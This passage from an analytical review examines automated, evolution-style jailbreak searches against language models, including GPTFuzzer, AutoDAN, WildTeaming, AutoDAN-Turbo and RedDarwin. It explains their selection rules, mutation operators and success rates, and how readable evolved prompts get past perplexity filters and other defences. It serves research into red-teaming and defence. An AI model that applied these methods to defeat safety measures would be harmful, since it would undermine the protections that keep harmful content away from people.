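When parents were chosen at random, the best template in the 2023 results still had a success rate of 37 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best human-written original. Much of that gain probably came from having several hundred more templates to choose from. Favouring successful parents raised the rate to between 55 and 60 percent. The 2024 results show the same pattern and are averages of five runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

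The method used to favour successful templates made less difference. In 2024, MCTS-Explore beat UCB by four percentage points, but its own results had a standard deviation of three points across runs. Ordinary tree search did slightly worse than UCB, so the family tree did not help without the two changes that MCTS-Explore makes. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) still cites MCTS-Explore's strong performance compared with choosing parents at random or in turn.

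Even the random version had some selection, because it discarded templates that got no answers. Neither paper reports a run that kept every altered copy regardless of success. The comparison therefore measures only how much it helps to choose good parents from an already filtered pool, and selection as a whole may contribute more.

### How much the operators contribute

To test the operators, Yu and colleagues ran the search with only one operator at a time in 2023. In 2024 they removed one and kept the other four. The figures are again percentages for Llama 2.

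| Operator | Best template, this operator only | Best five, this operator only | Best template without it | Best five without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37 | 55 | 54 | 82 |
| Crossover | 47 | 72 | 52 | 79 |
| Expand | 39 | 65 | 51 | 80 |
| Shorten | 23 | 49 | 55 | 83 |
| Rephrase | 32 | 59 | 56 | 84 |
| All five operators | 60 | 87 | 58 | 85 |

Crossover was the best single operator, at 47 percent, and Shorten was the worst, at 23 percent. Shorten hardly improved on the human-written templates, even though the program selected parents the same way. Selection needs useful variation, and condensing a template evidently provides little of it.

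All five operators together did much better than any one alone, but removing any one lowered the score by only two to six points. The operators seem able to replace each other. This includes crossover, since removing expand lowered the best template's score slightly more than removing crossover did.

Crossover and expand were the two best operators when used alone, and both tend to produce long templates. Yu and colleagues attribute crossover's success to combining the strengths of two templates, which would directly support the idea that recombining techniques is effective, but template length may be a simpler explanation. They suggest that models may be more vulnerable to longer templates and say that this needs further study. A fair test would compare crossover with an operator that adds the same amount of text from a single parent. In the archive that Shen and colleagues built, length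 and success were only weakly related.

### Rewriting without feedback

Yu and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could write good variants without a search by having it rewrite the best human-written template five times. They did not use the results to choose among the rewrites or guide new ones. The rewrites did about as well as the human originals. On the Llama 2 models, the five together got answers to fewer than 20 percent of the questions.

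GPTFuzzer did far better, but it had advantages besides feedback. It had five operators instead of one, and it was allowed 80,000 queries, enough to test more than 260 new templates on three models. The experiment shows that a handful of rewrites is not enough, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to feedback.

The researchers called this comparison "Masterkey", after a system that does much more than rewrite prompts. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on jailbreak prompts and rewrites of them, then trained it further by rewarding rewrites that worked. They compared it with ordinary language models that received the same 85 prompts and wrote ten variants of each. The table gives the average success rate over four kinds of forbidden content.

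| Who wrote the prompts | Success on GPT-3.5 (percent) | Success on GPT-4 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 10 |
| Full Masterkey system | 44 | 14 |

Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompts barely helped, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' result. The full system did about twice as well as the human originals, and it did worse when Deng and colleagues left out the reward training. Feedback therefore helped here too, although it changed the model that writes the prompts rather than the pool of prompts.

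GPT-4's rewrites were clearly better than GPT-3.5's, at least when used against GPT-3.5, even though neither model received any feedback. So a more capable writer can improve prompts without selection, as clever authors may do on forums.

### What came from the crowd

GPTFuzzer starts from prompts written by jailbreak users, but Yu and colleagues credit its procedure to Zalewski's software-testing tool AFL, which is itself an evolutionary search. The idea of imitating evolution thus reached jailbreak research through software testing. Some of GPTFuzzer's operators resemble what people do on forums, where users also reword, extend and merge prompts. But Yu and colleagues don't derive the operators from a study of users' behaviour or present the program as a model of it.

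GPTFuzzer's success shows that the prompts forum users shared are suitable material for evolutionary search, because altered copies often work, successful parents have more successful offspring, and choosing parents by their past success leads to better templates. It is not evidence that the users search in the same way. Whether a crowd benefits from these properties depends on whether its members also favour successful prompts.

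The program also depends on human-written templates for its ideas. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones and rarely reveal a new kind of attack. This is to be expected, since its operators only rework existing text. As a remedy, they propose having a language model write the starting templates instead of people.

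## AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm that starts from a DAN prompt

AutoDAN, another program from 2023, starts with a single DAN prompt rather than the 77 human-written templates that GPTFuzzer starts with. It uses probabilities from inside the target model, whereas GPTFuzzer uses only the model's answers. AutoDAN is also closer to a textbook genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search in which the candidates exchange parts.

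In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the advantages of two existing kinds of jailbreak. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied Jailbreak Chat.) Prompts like DAN are readable, but somebody has to write each one by hand, and they don't adapt when a company changes its model. The main automatic alternative was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which adds a string of tokens to the end of a forbidden question and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string. It chooses the replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output. The result is usually gibberish, which makes it easy to detect.

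### The starting population

Exchanging parts between identical prompts would change nothing, so AutoDAN first has GPT-4 rewrite the DAN prompt repeatedly, instructing it to keep the length the same. The rewrites keep the meaning but vary the vocabulary and sentence structure.

Liu and colleagues stayed close to a prompt that had already worked somewhere because that left far less text to search. They also wanted enough variety, because without it the whole population may settle on the same mediocre solution.

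AutoDAN runs a separate search for each forbidden question. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the start of the target model's answer contains no phrases from a list of typical refusals.

### Fitness as a probability

To score a prompt, AutoDAN calculates how likely the target model is to begin its answer with a particular agreeing phrase. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has already written the ones before it. The fitness score is the natural logarithm of that product:

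fitness = log P(agreeing phrase | prompt and question)

If the phrase has only two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.74 after the first, then the phrase has a probability of 0.37 and the prompt has a fitness of about −1. A fitness of 0 would mean that the model would always begin its response with the phrase.

AutoDAN's score fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. They used prompts that told the model to begin its reply agreeably, whereas AutoDAN searches for any wording that makes such an opening likely.

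A chatbot's website shows the answer the model gave, but not the probability of an answer it could have given instead. AutoDAN therefore needs a model that researchers can run on their own computers. They can then try the finished prompts on other models.

This access gives AutoDAN an advantage over a forum user, to whom two refusals look much the same. If one prompt gives the agreeing phrase a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a thousand, the model will almost certainly refuse both. AutoDAN scores them −13.8 and −6.9, so it can favor the second for further development. GPTFuzzer would score both zero and discard them.

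The forum user, however, can read the whole answer, whereas AutoDAN's fitness score covers only the opening phrase.

### Selection and the elite

The program chooses parents at random, but gives fitter prompts a better chance. A prompt's chance is

e^(its fitness) / sum of e^(fitness) over all the candidates

where e is about 2.718. With three candidates, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Fitness | e^fitness | Chance of selection |
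|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.51 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.31 |
| C | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.19 |

The third column adds up to 0.726, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. (The chances add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The fitness score is the logarithm of a probability, so the third column is that probability. A prompt that makes the agreeing phrase twice as likely is therefore twice as likely to become a parent. A prompt with a fitness of −1 is about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one with a fitness of −6.

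A good prompt can produce worse variants, and random selection can miss the best prompt. AutoDAN therefore copies the top 10 percent of prompts into the next round unchanged, a practice programmers call elitism. This ensures that the best score in the population never falls from one round to the next. Something similar happens on forums, because an old post stays available after somebody posts a worse version of it.

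### Swapping sentences and replacing words

The program changes the selected prompts at two levels. At the upper level, it pairs them up and, half the time, swaps blocks of sentences between them at up to five breakpoints. Each resulting prompt then has a 1 percent chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it again.

At the lower level, the program scores individual words. It takes the average fitness of all the prompts that contain a word, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round so that a single lucky round counts for less. The best-scoring words may then replace near-synonyms in other prompts.

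In the earlier lighthouse example, suppose the word "tale" occurs in two prompts, with fitness scores of −1 and −2, and that its own score in the previous round was −2.5. The program averages the two fitness scores to get −1.5, then averages that with −2.5 to get a new score of −2. If that puts "tale" among the top words, it may replace "story" in other prompts. The program does five rounds of word replacement for every round of sentence swapping.

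A word can also score well just because it happens to occur in good prompts. Biologists call the genetic equivalent hitchhiking, in which a gene that does nothing useful spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

GPTFuzzer's crossover uses a language model to blend two templates, which can smooth over contradictions. AutoDAN's crossover cuts and joins text without regard to meaning, but a sentence from one prompt usually fits into another because all the prompts are rewrites of the same original. For the same reason, crossover in AutoDAN mostly recombines wordings and cannot bring in a new technique from a second original.

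### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. When a rule that looks for refusal phrases scored the answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handcrafted DAN prompt succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, GCG 45.4 percent and AutoDAN 60.8 percent. When GPT-4 scored them, the rates were 3.5, 43.1 and 65.6 percent. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, since it agreed with a majority of human raters on 90 percent of a sample of 50 answers, compared with 76 percent for the rule.

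The comparison with DAN is uneven because AutoDAN generated a new prompt for every request, while the DAN prompt stayed the same. In a fairer test, the researchers took the prompt AutoDAN had evolved for one request and tried it on the next 20. It succeeded 28.1 percent of the time on Llama 2, compared with 12.9 percent for GCG's suffixes. So evolution produced better templates than the DAN prompt it started from, but about half of AutoDAN's success depended on tailoring the prompt to the request.

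Prompts evolved on Llama 2 also succeeded 65.8 percent of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but less than 1 percent of the time on GPT-4.

Others who ran AutoDAN on Llama 2 got much lower success rates. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, used the same 520 requests with a stricter judge, which counts off-topic answers as failures. *HarmBench* (2024), a standardised comparison of jailbreak methods, used its own questions. The table gives the rates in percent. For *HarmBench*, the human column is an average over a set of templates from online communities.

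| Target and test | Human prompts | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Liu and colleagues | 2.3 | 45.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2, Lin and colleagues | 0.4 | 41.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama 2, *HarmBench* | 0.8 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna, Liu and colleagues | 34.2 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| Vicuna, Lin and colleagues | 9.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Vicuna, *HarmBench* | 39.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 |

In all three tests, AutoDAN matched GCG on Vicuna, a model with little safety training. The tests' results for Llama 2 conflict sharply, and *HarmBench* found AutoDAN no better on that model than asking the question directly.

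The system message may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 without one and acknowledge that their search does poorly when the model has a robust one. If the model is almost certain to refuse every prompt in the population, selection may have little basis for choosing among them. *HarmBench* also replaced commercial helper models such as GPT-4 with the open model Mixtral to save money, which can make a method less effective.

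Lin and colleagues also found that GCG's score improved smoothly during the search, while AutoDAN's fluctuated. They conclude that AutoDAN succeeds mostly through the random part of its search, and much less by steadily improving its fitness score. If they are right, AutoDAN's success depends less on selection than its design suggests, and more on the quality of its random variations.

Newer defences soon stopped AutoDAN almost completely. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that AutoDAN had success rates of 0.4 and 0 percent against two of them, while human testers had rates of 51.7 and 75.4 percent. The testers had an easier task because they could spread an attack over a whole conversation, and they could also change their approach after each reply.

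### Perplexity filters

GCG's gibberish is easy to detect because language models find it extremely surprising. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines for a text of n tokens as

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, the fourth root of that is 0.178, and the perplexity is 1 / 0.178 = 5.6. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Perplexity is fairly low for ordinary prose and very high for a random string of tokens.

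A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the prompts from the Llama 2 experiment. The DAN prompt scored 23, while AutoDAN's prompts averaged 54 and GCG's averaged 1,028. With a filter, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 45.4 percent to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 60.8 percent. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 100 requests, where a filter cut GCG's successes from 40 to 1 and stopped none of AutoDAN's 11.

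AutoDAN's prompts get past the filter largely because they descend from a readable DAN prompt. Sentence swaps, synonyms and GPT-4's rewrites mostly preserve that readability, although the fitness score does not reward it.

AutoDAN's prompts are not quite as natural as the original, though, and a more sensitive filter can detect this. *LatentBreak* (2025) measured perplexity in a ten-token window sliding along the prompt, and rejected the prompt if the highest value exceeded a threshold. This filter rejected only 0.5 percent of harmless prompts, but it cut the success rates of both AutoDAN and GCG to almost zero. A few odd words hardly affect the average perplexity of a long prompt, but they stand out in a short window. Replacing words one at a time could easily introduce such words, although *LatentBreak* does not test this explanation.

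Stricter filters are also more likely to reject harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, warns that this may happen to code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. An attacker can also include perplexity in the score that guides the search. When *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried this with a gradient-based attack, the prompts almost always passed a filter that checked the whole text, but passed a windowed filter less reliably.

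Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 attempts with fluent jailbreak prompts. The filter flagged none of them, though 346 succeeded.

Another defence has a language model reword each message before the target model sees it. Liu and colleagues found that rewording cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 97 to 6 percent, and AutoDAN's from 97 to 68 percent. But on Llama 2, Lin and colleagues found that it cut AutoDAN's successes from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100. An evolved prompt that works on a resistant model may depend on its exact wording, which would make it a poor parent for new prompts.

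### How much the DAN prompt contributes

Liu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN by adding its components one at a time. The GPT-3.5 figures are for prompts evolved on Llama 2, and the last column is the average computing time per request.

| Version | Success on Llama 2 (percent) | Success on GPT-3.5 (percent) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm without DAN | 27.3 | 30.2 | 838 |
| With DAN as the starting prompt | 41.5 | 45.4 | 767 |
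| With rewriting by GPT-4 as well | 56.2 | 61.9 | 723 |
| With word replacement as well | 60.8 | 65.8 | 715 |

Starting from DAN added 14 percentage points to the success rate on Llama 2, about as much as GPT-4's rewriting added and three times as much as the word-level search. It also made the search slightly faster, because successful searches end early. Yet the DAN prompt by itself worked on only 2.3 percent of requests. It was far more useful as a starting point for the search than as a finished prompt, as were the 47 templates that failed on Llama 2 in the GPTFuzzer experiments.

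The 14 points measure how much better DAN works as a seed than a plainer instruction. For the version without DAN, the researchers started from another prompt of similar length, which told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query. A person wrote this prompt too, and it contains a simple form of role-play. The experiment therefore doesn't test how much a human-written seed helps compared with none, and that difference could be much larger.

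The gap between starting from DAN and starting from a plain instruction could also be smaller in a different version of the program, because Liu and colleagues added the components in only one order. They introduced DAN while the program was still making variations by simple synonym replacement. If GPT-4 had done the rewriting from the start, the program might have improved the plain instruction enough to close some of the gap. In GPTFuzzer's longer searches, the choice of starting templates made little difference.

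GPT-4 probably contributes most through the starting population. It writes the initial variants of the DAN prompt but rewrites only one in a hundred offspring during the search. In a separate test on 100 requests, Liu and colleagues replaced those initial variants with versions made by swapping in synonyms from a dictionary, and the success rate fell from 51 to 33 percent.

None of these versions removes selection. A version that chose parents at random would have helped show whether the search relies on fitness or, as Lin and colleagues believe, mainly on luck and good variations.

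### Open Sesame

A genetic search can run without human jailbreak prompts. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) started from strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens drawn at random from the target model's vocabulary. They searched for a single string that would jailbreak the model when added to any forbidden question.

Each round began by testing every string on 50 randomly chosen questions. To pick a parent, the program drew two strings at random and took the fitter one. Two parents then swapped all their tokens after a random point, and mutation replaced random tokens. The best fifth of the population survived unchanged. With 10 strings and 100 rounds, this took 10 × 50 × 100 = 50,000 queries, and with 30 strings it took 150,000.

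Lapid and colleagues used another program to convert each answer, and a target phrase that agrees to the request, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The similarity of the two lists was the fitness score. This method needs only the text of the answer, not the model's probabilities, so it would work through a chatbot's website. It also gives a graded score, whereas GPTFuzzer's judge gives a yes or no.

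The evolved strings succeeded on about 98 percent of the test questions with Llama 2, but this figure is not comparable to AutoDAN's 60.8 percent. The experimenters had also instructed the model to open with one fixed phrase if it knew the answer and another if it did not. They counted an answer as a success if it began with the first phrase and contained none of a few typical refusals, a test that barely checks the answer's content. By this measure, Llama 2 succeeded on 16.3 percent of the questions before they added any string.

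They took the idea for that instruction from manual jailbreaking, so even this search, which began with random tokens, used a technique people had already discovered.

The evolved strings were gibberish, and Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might catch them. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), which describes a more recent genetic search for suffixes, notes the same weakness. Random tokens can evolve into a working suffix, but this fitness score doesn't reward readable sentences.

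### Another method called AutoDAN

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), at the University of Maryland and Adobe, gave the name *AutoDAN* to a different program that does produce readable text without a human seed. It isn't a genetic algorithm. It has no population and no crossover, and it writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time. For each position, it looks for a token that makes the agreeing answer more likely and is also a plausible continuation of the text so far. Like GCG, it uses gradients to find candidates. (*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which collects strategies instead of evolving wording, is a third program.)

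The resulting prompts had lower perplexity than typical user messages. Some used the same strategies as human-written jailbreak prompts, although nobody had given the program any examples. Novices in the fake news study likewise came up with role-play themselves, so prompts that share a technique don't necessarily share an ancestor.

The program still drew on human writing to produce these strategies, because it judged readability with a language model trained on such writing. That writing may have included discussions of jailbreaks.

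### What a fair test of seeding would need

Open Sesame and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN use different fitness scores, mutations, prompt lengths and judges, so comparing their results can't show what the human-written seed contributes. A fair test would run one program on the same model and questions, with the same number of queries, and change only the starting population. The populations compared would need to include at least human-written jailbreak prompts, ordinary human text of the same length, machine-written prompts and random tokens. Each kind would need several samples and repeated runs, because a single DAN prompt may be unusually good or bad.

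The starting populations should also be equally varied. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) started a genetic algorithm from four selections of 35 character descriptions: the most varied, the least varied, and those that initially produced the most and the fewest refusals. Over 20 rounds on GPT-4o-mini, variety mattered more than initial success. AutoDAN starts from a single DAN prompt and relies on GPT-4 to vary it. Because all of AutoDAN's prompts descend from that one, it is unsurprising that researchers later found them nearly identical.

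Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, came closer to a fair test. They ran AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and their own search program from each of three sets of starting prompts, and all three programs tended to do best with the set that Hsu and colleagues had written. Good starting prompts apparently help quite different search programs. By contrast, *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) found no significant difference between three random selections from one collection of attack prompts, as one would expect if the selections were of similar quality.

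Hsu and colleagues also have some evidence about what a human-written seed provides. Their program can start without one, but its prompts then have high perplexity. When they made it favour readable text, its success rate dropped by more than 10 percentage points on both Llama models. When they instead started from one of AutoDAN's handcrafted prompts, success was higher and perplexity lower in most cases.

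Separating human ideas from human text is harder. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that draws on a library of attack methods. The program succeeded 75 percent of the time with only human-devised methods, 78 percent with only methods that a language model had proposed, and 82 percent with both. The language model had presumably read about jailbreaks in its training data, so the 78 percent result is weak evidence that human seeds are dispensable. The same problem affects AutoDAN, where GPT-4 rewrites the starting prompt. A strict test would need a helper model trained only on text from before people began sharing jailbreak prompts.

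## Searches that recombine techniques instead of wording

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN rework the text of existing prompts, so their results tend to resemble the originals. People who share jailbreak prompts can also reuse just the idea behind a trick and write a new prompt around it. Since 2024, several programs have worked in a similar way, keeping a stock of techniques and having a language model write new prompts from a selection of them.

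### Techniques from chat logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildTeaming, a program that takes its techniques from messages people sent to chatbots. The researchers searched the WildChat and LMSYS collections for chats where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message or the answer. They kept the messages that also got a harmful answer from a model with only light safety training, which left 16,854 messages.

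The researchers read about 200 of these messages and drew up a list of 35 techniques. GPT-4 then reduced every message to its plain request and noted the techniques surrounding it, including any not on the list. It found 105,438 uses of techniques, or about six per message. Grouping those with similar definitions produced 5,688 clusters.

Some of these techniques, such as asking politely or demanding a very long story, are hardly tricks. GPT-4 also found about two techniques per prompt in existing safety-training data, which the researchers consider barely adversarial. The average of six therefore probably includes some ordinary features of requests. Still, the messages contained about as many techniques on average as the 6.6 found in 666 templates from Shen and colleagues' archive.

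WildTeaming writes a new prompt by picking several techniques at random and giving their definitions to a language model, which rewrites a plain request to use as many of them as it can. Two filters then discard prompts that have gone off topic or become harmless. Neither filter uses the target model's answer, and a prompt's success doesn't affect which techniques are picked next.

This is recombination with almost no selection. The only exceptions are that the original messages had all worked on a weak model, and that in the main test the researchers always included a prescribed opening for the answer and drew the other techniques at random.

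### One working prompt or five

The WildTeaming paper compared its method with PAIR and AutoDAN on 159 harmful requests. Unlike WildTeaming, PAIR uses feedback, rewriting its prompt after seeing each answer. Yet WildTeaming found a working prompt about as often. On Vicuna, WildTeaming succeeded for 93.1 percent of requests, PAIR for 94.3 percent and AutoDAN for 89.3 percent. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded for 79.9 percent and PAIR for 78.6 percent. These are old models, and Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that selection had little left to improve.

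A second test measured how many different working prompts each method could find in 30 attempts per request. Two prompts counted as different if a score for similarity of meaning was below 0.75. The researchers calculated the share of requests for which a method found at least one working prompt, at least two, and so on up to five, then averaged the five shares:

score = (share with 1 + share with 2 + share with 3 + share with 4 + share with 5) / 5

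| Target model | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.1 | 59.5 | 19.4 |
| Mixtral | 87.2 | 61.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 60.1 | 44.9 | – |

A method that finds one working prompt for every request but never a second scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20. AutoDAN's 19.4 on Vicuna therefore means that it found one for about 97 percent of requests and practically never another. (It could not run on GPT-4, which does not reveal the probabilities it needs.)

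AutoDAN's prompts for Vicuna, all rewrites of one DAN prompt, had an average similarity of 0.97. The test is harsh, since AutoDAN was only meant to find one prompt per request, but it does show the drawback of a narrow search. Someone who wants to know all the ways a model can fail would learn little from 30 AutoDAN prompts.

### How many techniques to combine

In a smaller test on Vicuna with 41 requests, the researchers varied the number of techniques. The table gives the same score for different working prompts. It counts the prescribed opening as a technique because that reading of the researchers' labels best fits their conclusion that four techniques work best.

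| Techniques in the prompt | All random | Prescribed opening and random others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4 | – |
| 2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 86.8 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| 6 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| 7 | – | 84.4 |

The score rises with the number of techniques up to four, then levels off. The small changes after that mean little, because one more working prompt for a single request shifts the score by half a point.

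The gain was in variety. WildTeaming found at least one working prompt for 39 of the 41 requests with one random technique, and for 37 with six. Including the prescribed opening helped by four to seven points, however many techniques were used. Three techniques including the opening did better than any number chosen at random, which suggests that the choice of techniques matters more than their number.

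### Learning which combinations to try

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, added feedback to WildTeaming's material, using 50,500 of its questions and 13,311 of its techniques. Pairing each question with one technique gives about 670 million combinations, and using two techniques per question gives more than 8 trillion. A program can try only a tiny fraction of these, so it has to learn something from each attempt that applies to others.

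In each round, the program picks 500 combinations of techniques at random, and a small neural network predicts how well each would do. Each prediction is a bell curve of possible scores, which is wider for combinations unlike those the network has seen. The program draws one number at random from each curve and uses the combination with the highest number.

If the network predicts 0.5 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for a less familiar one, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second will have the higher draw about one time in four. Like the UCB rule in GPTFuzzer, this sampling gives promising but uncertain options a chance to be tried.

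A language model then writes the prompt, the target model answers, a judge rates the answer, and the network adjusts its predictions. The network works with numbers that represent the meaning of each text, so a success with one technique also raises its predictions for similar ones. The program never reuses a successful combination, so only the updated predictions carry over to the next round, without any of the earlier wording.

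Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of three models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded with random choice and with two settings of the program, one that explores more and one that concentrates on what has worked.

| Target model | Random | More exploration | More concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 16 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 25 | 56 |

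Feedback clearly helped, but the network chose the questions as well as the techniques, so it could improve its score by asking easier questions. On Llama 3 70B, random choice had 876 successes on 864 different questions, while the concentrating version had 4,500 successes on only 1,052. Its questions also became more alike, although its techniques stayed varied. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the models' defenses are stronger on some subjects than on others, but not necessarily stronger against some kinds of technique. If so, much of what the network learned was which questions to choose.

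Another test avoided this problem by using a fixed set of questions, the 400 in HarmBench. The program had up to 150 attempts at each question and succeeded on all of them with Mistral 7B and on 93.4 percent with Llama 3 70B. But the test didn't compare the program with random choice. If each random attempt had a 9 percent chance of success, at least one in 150 would almost certainly succeed, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

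As in the WildTeaming test, combining more techniques brought variety but no higher chance of success. With random choice, three techniques worked 25.0 percent of the time on Mistral 7B and 17.7 percent on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25.2 and 18.3 percent for one technique. The concentrating version's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 56 to 37 percent when it had to choose three, perhaps because there were so many more combinations to learn about. It did succeed on more distinct questions, 2,725 instead of 1,900.

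### A library of strategies

Zymet and colleagues' program can only choose from the techniques it starts with, while the program in *AutoDAN-Turbo* starts with none and builds its own collection. One language model writes prompts and another scores the answers. When one attempt scores higher than another, a third model compares the two prompts, then names and briefly defines whatever seems to have made the difference, which the researchers call a strategy.

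The program files each strategy under the answer that the weaker prompt had received. When the target later gives a similar answer, the program looks up what helped before:

- If the best strategy had raised the score by more than 5 points, the writer uses that one.
- If the improvements were between 2 and 5 points, the writer receives all of those strategies and may combine them.
- If none reached 2 points, the writer must avoid them and think of something else.

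AutoDAN-Turbo's approach resembles what an experienced forum user might do after a refusal. It links each strategy to the situation in which it helped, while GPTFuzzer tracks only each template's overall record.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7 percent of HarmBench questions across eight models from 2023 and 2024. The next best method, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight fixed strategies, reached 33.1 percent. AutoDAN-Turbo had practised on the same questions for five rounds before the test. This practice probably did not decide the result, because the other programs had the same total number of attempts, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than four points on questions it had not practised on.

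It is harder to say how much the library itself contributes. The researchers built one with 21 strategies by attacking Llama 2 7B, then used it on Google's Gemini Pro. With Llama 2 7B writing the prompts, the attacks succeeded on 48.0 percent of questions. With the more capable Llama 3 70B and the same library, they succeeded on 64.4 percent. Letting the program add new strategies raised this only to 65.9 percent. The better writer therefore increased the success rate about ten times as much as the extra strategies did, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could improve jailbreak prompts without any feedback.

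The researchers also added seven techniques from research papers. Doing this at the start raised success rates by about two points. When they waited until the program had run for 3,000 attempts without finding anything new, the same seven techniques raised them by four to five points. The researchers explain the difference by recombination, since a full library offers more to combine the newcomers with. The numbers fit, because the library grew by 13 or 14 strategies after the late addition, more than the seven that came from papers. (This leaves out one of the four comparisons, whose starting value is ten points lower than the same result elsewhere in the paper.)

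### RedDarwin

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, evolved whole attack methods. They turned each of 47 published jailbreak methods into a program with a common format. Unlike a template, a program can hold a conversation over several turns, get help from another model or run its own search. The 47 include GPTFuzzer, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, so RedDarwin is partly an evolutionary search over other search methods.

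RedDarwin took its seeds from research papers rather than forums. It draws indirectly on some crowd-written prompts, since GPTFuzzer's templates came from Jailbreak Chat, but it mainly tests whether researchers' ideas can be recombined.

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, produces new programs in three ways:

- Revision changes one program but keeps its central idea.
- Combination builds a program from parts of two others.
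- Discovery creates a program without assigned parents, although the agent can see the existing programs and the record of earlier attempts.

Revision corresponds to mutation and combination to crossover, but the changes are not random. The agent reads the full record of a program's attempts, works out why they failed, edits the code and tests it again. In this respect, the agent resembles a forum user more than GPTFuzzer does.

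RedDarwin tests each new program with 50 harmful requests on four target models. It keeps the program only if it succeeds more often than the program or programs it came from or, for a discovery, more often than similar existing programs. Of 72 candidates, 65 passed. The agent can still consult the records of those that failed.

### Judging parents by their offspring

RedDarwin chooses parents for a combination by how well their earlier offspring did and ignores how well the parents did themselves. Cattle breeders have a similar practice: they judge a bull by how much milk its daughters give. For each possible parent, the program uses a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is:

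Beta(1 + sum of offspring success rates, 1 + sum of offspring failure rates)

A parent with no offspring has Beta(1, 1), which is flat and has a mean of 0.5. Suppose a parent has two offspring, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.7. The success rates total 1.6 and the failure rates total 0.4. Adding these to the starting values gives Beta(2.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 2.6 / (2.6 + 1.4) = 0.65. This is lower than the offspring's average of 0.8 because two offspring are not much evidence.

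The program draws a number from each parent's curve and favours parents with high draws. The number drawn for an untried parent can easily be higher than the number for one with good offspring, so the untried parent may still be chosen.

The search made only 15 combinations in five rounds, so most programs never became parents and the rule had little data to work with. One parent still illustrates the rule's purpose. A revised version of h4rm3l, a published system for composing prompts, succeeded 75.5 percent of the time, less often than four other revised programs. But the seven combinations that had it as a parent averaged 95 percent, compared with 74 percent for the other eight. By the end, the curve for the revised h4rm3l had a mean of 0.85.

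The rule gives both parents equal credit, so a poor parent can benefit from a good partner, like the hitchhiking words in AutoDAN.

RedDarwin rejected one combination that scored 24 points below its better parent. But the agent reused part of it in two later combinations, one of which succeeded on every request with all four models.

### What revision and combination added

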